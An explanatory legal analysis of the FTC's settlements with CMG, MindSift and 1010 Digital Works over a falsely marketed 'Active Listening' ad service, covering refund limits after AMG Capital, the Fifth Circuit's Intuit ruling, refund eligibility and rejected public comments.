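A company that violates an FTC order may have to pay both redress and civil penalties. According to the law firm Hudson Cook, a provider of business credit reports agreed to pay $3.7 million in redress and more than $2 million in civil penalties to settle claims that it had violated a 2022 FTC order.

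### How AMG Capital limits refunds

For about four decades, the FTC recovered money for consumers mainly through Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. That section lets the agency ask a federal court for a "permanent injunction", an order to stop doing something. Lower courts had held that they could also order refunds under it.

The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Scott Tucker's payday-loan companies had misled borrowers about what they would have to repay, and a lower court had ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. The justices ruled unanimously that Section 13(b) did not authorise the payment. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that an injunction deals with future conduct, not compensation for the past. Congress had provided for refunds in Section 19 of the Act, with conditions that the FTC could avoid if Section 13(b) already allowed it to recover money.

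Under Section 19, the FTC can go straight to court for refunds if a company has broken one of the agency's specific rules. The FTC accused CMG only of ordinary deception, and seeking refunds for that takes two steps. The agency must first win an order in its own administrative proceeding, then sue in federal court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent".

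CMG's claim that it relied on its vendor would have been more useful at the second step, where CMG could have argued that a reasonable company would have believed MindSift. The FTC could have replied that CMG heard customers' doubts and responded with scripted answers instead of evidence. That would have been a good argument, but the FTC could still have won the deception case and failed to get refunds.

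The time limit was also a problem, because the FTC must generally begin its administrative case for this kind of claim within three years of the conduct. If it had filed a contested complaint when it announced the settlements on 21 May 2026, any sales before 21 May 2023 would have been too old to include.

By settling, the FTC secured money for buyers without years of litigation but gave up the chance of recovering more. CMG avoided the cost of a trial and any finding that it acted dishonestly.

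### The Intuit ruling

The first step toward refunds became less secure in March 2026, when the Fifth Circuit threw out an in-house FTC order against Intuit. The order concerned advertisements that called Intuit's TurboTax software free, although many taxpayers did not qualify for the free version. According to PPC Land, the court questioned the agency's power to decide deceptive-advertising claims itself.

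Critics object that the same commissioners vote to bring a charge and later decide whether the company broke the law. They argue that the Constitution reserves many such disputes for independent judges. Their argument gained strength in 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the US securities regulator could not impose penalties for fraud in-house, because the accused had a right to a jury. The FTC can point out that its in-house orders normally require a company to stop a practice and do not impose penalties.

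The objection is much weaker when a company has agreed to the order. CMG gave up its right to a hearing and to challenge the order in court, and people can usually waive the right to have a judge decide their case. The government would still have to go to federal court to seek penalties for a violation.

A company might still argue that its consent cannot give an agency a power the Constitution withholds. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2015, when it allowed bankruptcy judges to decide certain claims with the parties' consent. The comparison is imperfect because federal courts do not supervise the FTC the way they supervise bankruptcy judges. Even so, CMG would have difficulty escaping an order it had signed.

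The ruling may matter more for future FTC settlements. A company can appeal an in-house FTC order in any circuit where it used the disputed practice or does business, so a national advertiser could often choose the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. If that court overturns the FTC's orders, the agency cannot then sue for refunds under Section 19, so companies have less reason to offer money. Nobody has shown that the ruling affected the $880,000, and the parties may have agreed on that figure before March.

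### Who can be repaid

In its May 2026 announcement, the FTC said it would use all three payments for "CMG customers impacted by these practices". That excludes any business that bought Active Listening directly from MindSift or 1010 Digital Works. Both firms offered it directly in 2023, according to the FTC's complaint against 1010 Digital Works.

The orders are broader than the announcement. The FTC requires MindSift to provide enough information to repay "all purchasers" of the services described in its complaint, which would include direct customers. PPC Land reports that all three orders contain this requirement. The FTC could therefore repay direct customers, but the orders do not give any buyer a right to a refund. The complaints identify no direct buyers of Active Listening, so there may have been few or none.

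The refunds would cover only advertisers' losses, because the FTC charged the companies with misleading advertisers. The FTC does not plan to pay people whose email addresses were on the lists or people who worried that their phones were recording them.

How much each buyer gets will depend on how much all the eligible buyers spent in total, which the FTC has not published. If they spent $1.86 million and the FTC divided the $930,000 in proportion to their losses, each would get back about half, before administrative costs. An air-conditioning company that paid $100 a day for 90 days would receive about $4,500 of its $9,000. If the buyers spent only $465,000, the FTC could repay them in full and have roughly half the money left. It could spend the remainder on related relief, such as public information, and would have to send anything unused to the US Treasury.

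There is no public sign that refunds have begun. In late August, The Desk still described them as "potential", and the orders set no deadline for paying them. The companies say they have already given the FTC their customer information, so the agency may be able to contact buyers without asking them to apply.

### Whether the buyers deserve refunds

The refunds will go to businesses that tried to buy information from other people's private conversations. The FTC's complaint quotes CMG's website acknowledging how this might look: "Creepy? Sure." It is fair to ask why the government should repay, for example, an air-conditioning company that wanted to know what families were saying in private.

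Buyers who simply trusted CMG have a good defense. CMG told them people had opted in and reassured those who asked whether the service was legal, and few small businesses have a lawyer who could check such an answer. The defense is weaker for buyers who heard CMG's explanation of the consent and bought the service anyway. That explanation began "You may not realize it", which gave them reason to suspect that the people being recorded didn't know.

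A better argument for refunds applies even if the buyers were not innocent. Without refunds, CMG could keep money it had obtained by deception, and other sellers would learn that they could safely cheat anyone willing to buy something questionable. In a private lawsuit, a court will sometimes refuse to help a customer who took part in the wrongdoing, but the FTC acts for the public, and its purpose includes discouraging other sellers from deceiving buyers.

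The buyers also didn't invade anyone's privacy with voice data, because there was no voice data. Even a full refund would only return what they had paid, so it would not reward them for trying.

Repaying all purchasers is more practical than excluding those who knew or suspected that people had not agreed to be recorded, even if a few buyers deserve little sympathy. To exclude them, the FTC would have had to find out what each salesperson said and what each customer believed, perhaps for refunds of a few thousand dollars, and the cost could have come out of the same fund.

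### The public comments

The FTC received two comments on the proposed settlements, according to RBR. The Center for AI and Digital Policy may have written both. In its reply to the center, the FTC thanked it for comments on the MindSift and 1010 Digital Works agreements, but the agency does not say whether these were the two it counted.

Besides asking for consent, data deletion and a broader definition of voice data, the Center wanted the FTC to ban the two suppliers from selling surveillance products or transferring data. It also asked for governance programs to supervise the companies' conduct and for "algorithmic disgorgement", which means making a company destroy software it built with improperly obtained data.

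The FTC rejected all the proposals and made the orders final without changes, mainly because no eavesdropping had taken place. That is a convincing reason to reject algorithmic disgorgement, because the suppliers could not have trained software on voice data they never had.

The answer is less convincing on governance programs. The companies allegedly made claims that their own records contradicted, and a rule requiring someone to check each claim against those records might have prevented this. The FTC evidently thought the recordkeeping terms and the threat of penalties were enough.

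### What the orders leave alone

The companies may still buy email lists from data brokers and resell them at any markup, as long as they describe the lists accurately. The FTC calls this "an industry practice" in its complaints and does not say it is illegal. The orders do not require the companies to tell people that their addresses were on the Active Listening lists, or to delete the addresses. Pixel Envy, which considers ordinary data collection the real privacy problem, would have reason to be disappointed by these terms.

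The orders also do not ban collecting voice data, though wiretap laws and Section 5 would still apply to a service that really listened to people.

Buyers who think their refund is too small can still sue the companies under state law. They would have to prove their own case, because the companies admitted no wrongdoing.

No individual has to pay anything. The FTC did not charge Dmitriy Shteynbuk, the owner of 1010 Digital Works, or any CMG executive. The orders cover officers and owners when they act for the companies or together with them. If Shteynbuk closed 1010 Digital Works and started an unrelated marketing firm, the FTC might have difficulty enforcing the order against him. Charging him personally would have avoided this problem, but to recover money from him, the FTC would have needed to prove that he knew something about the deception.
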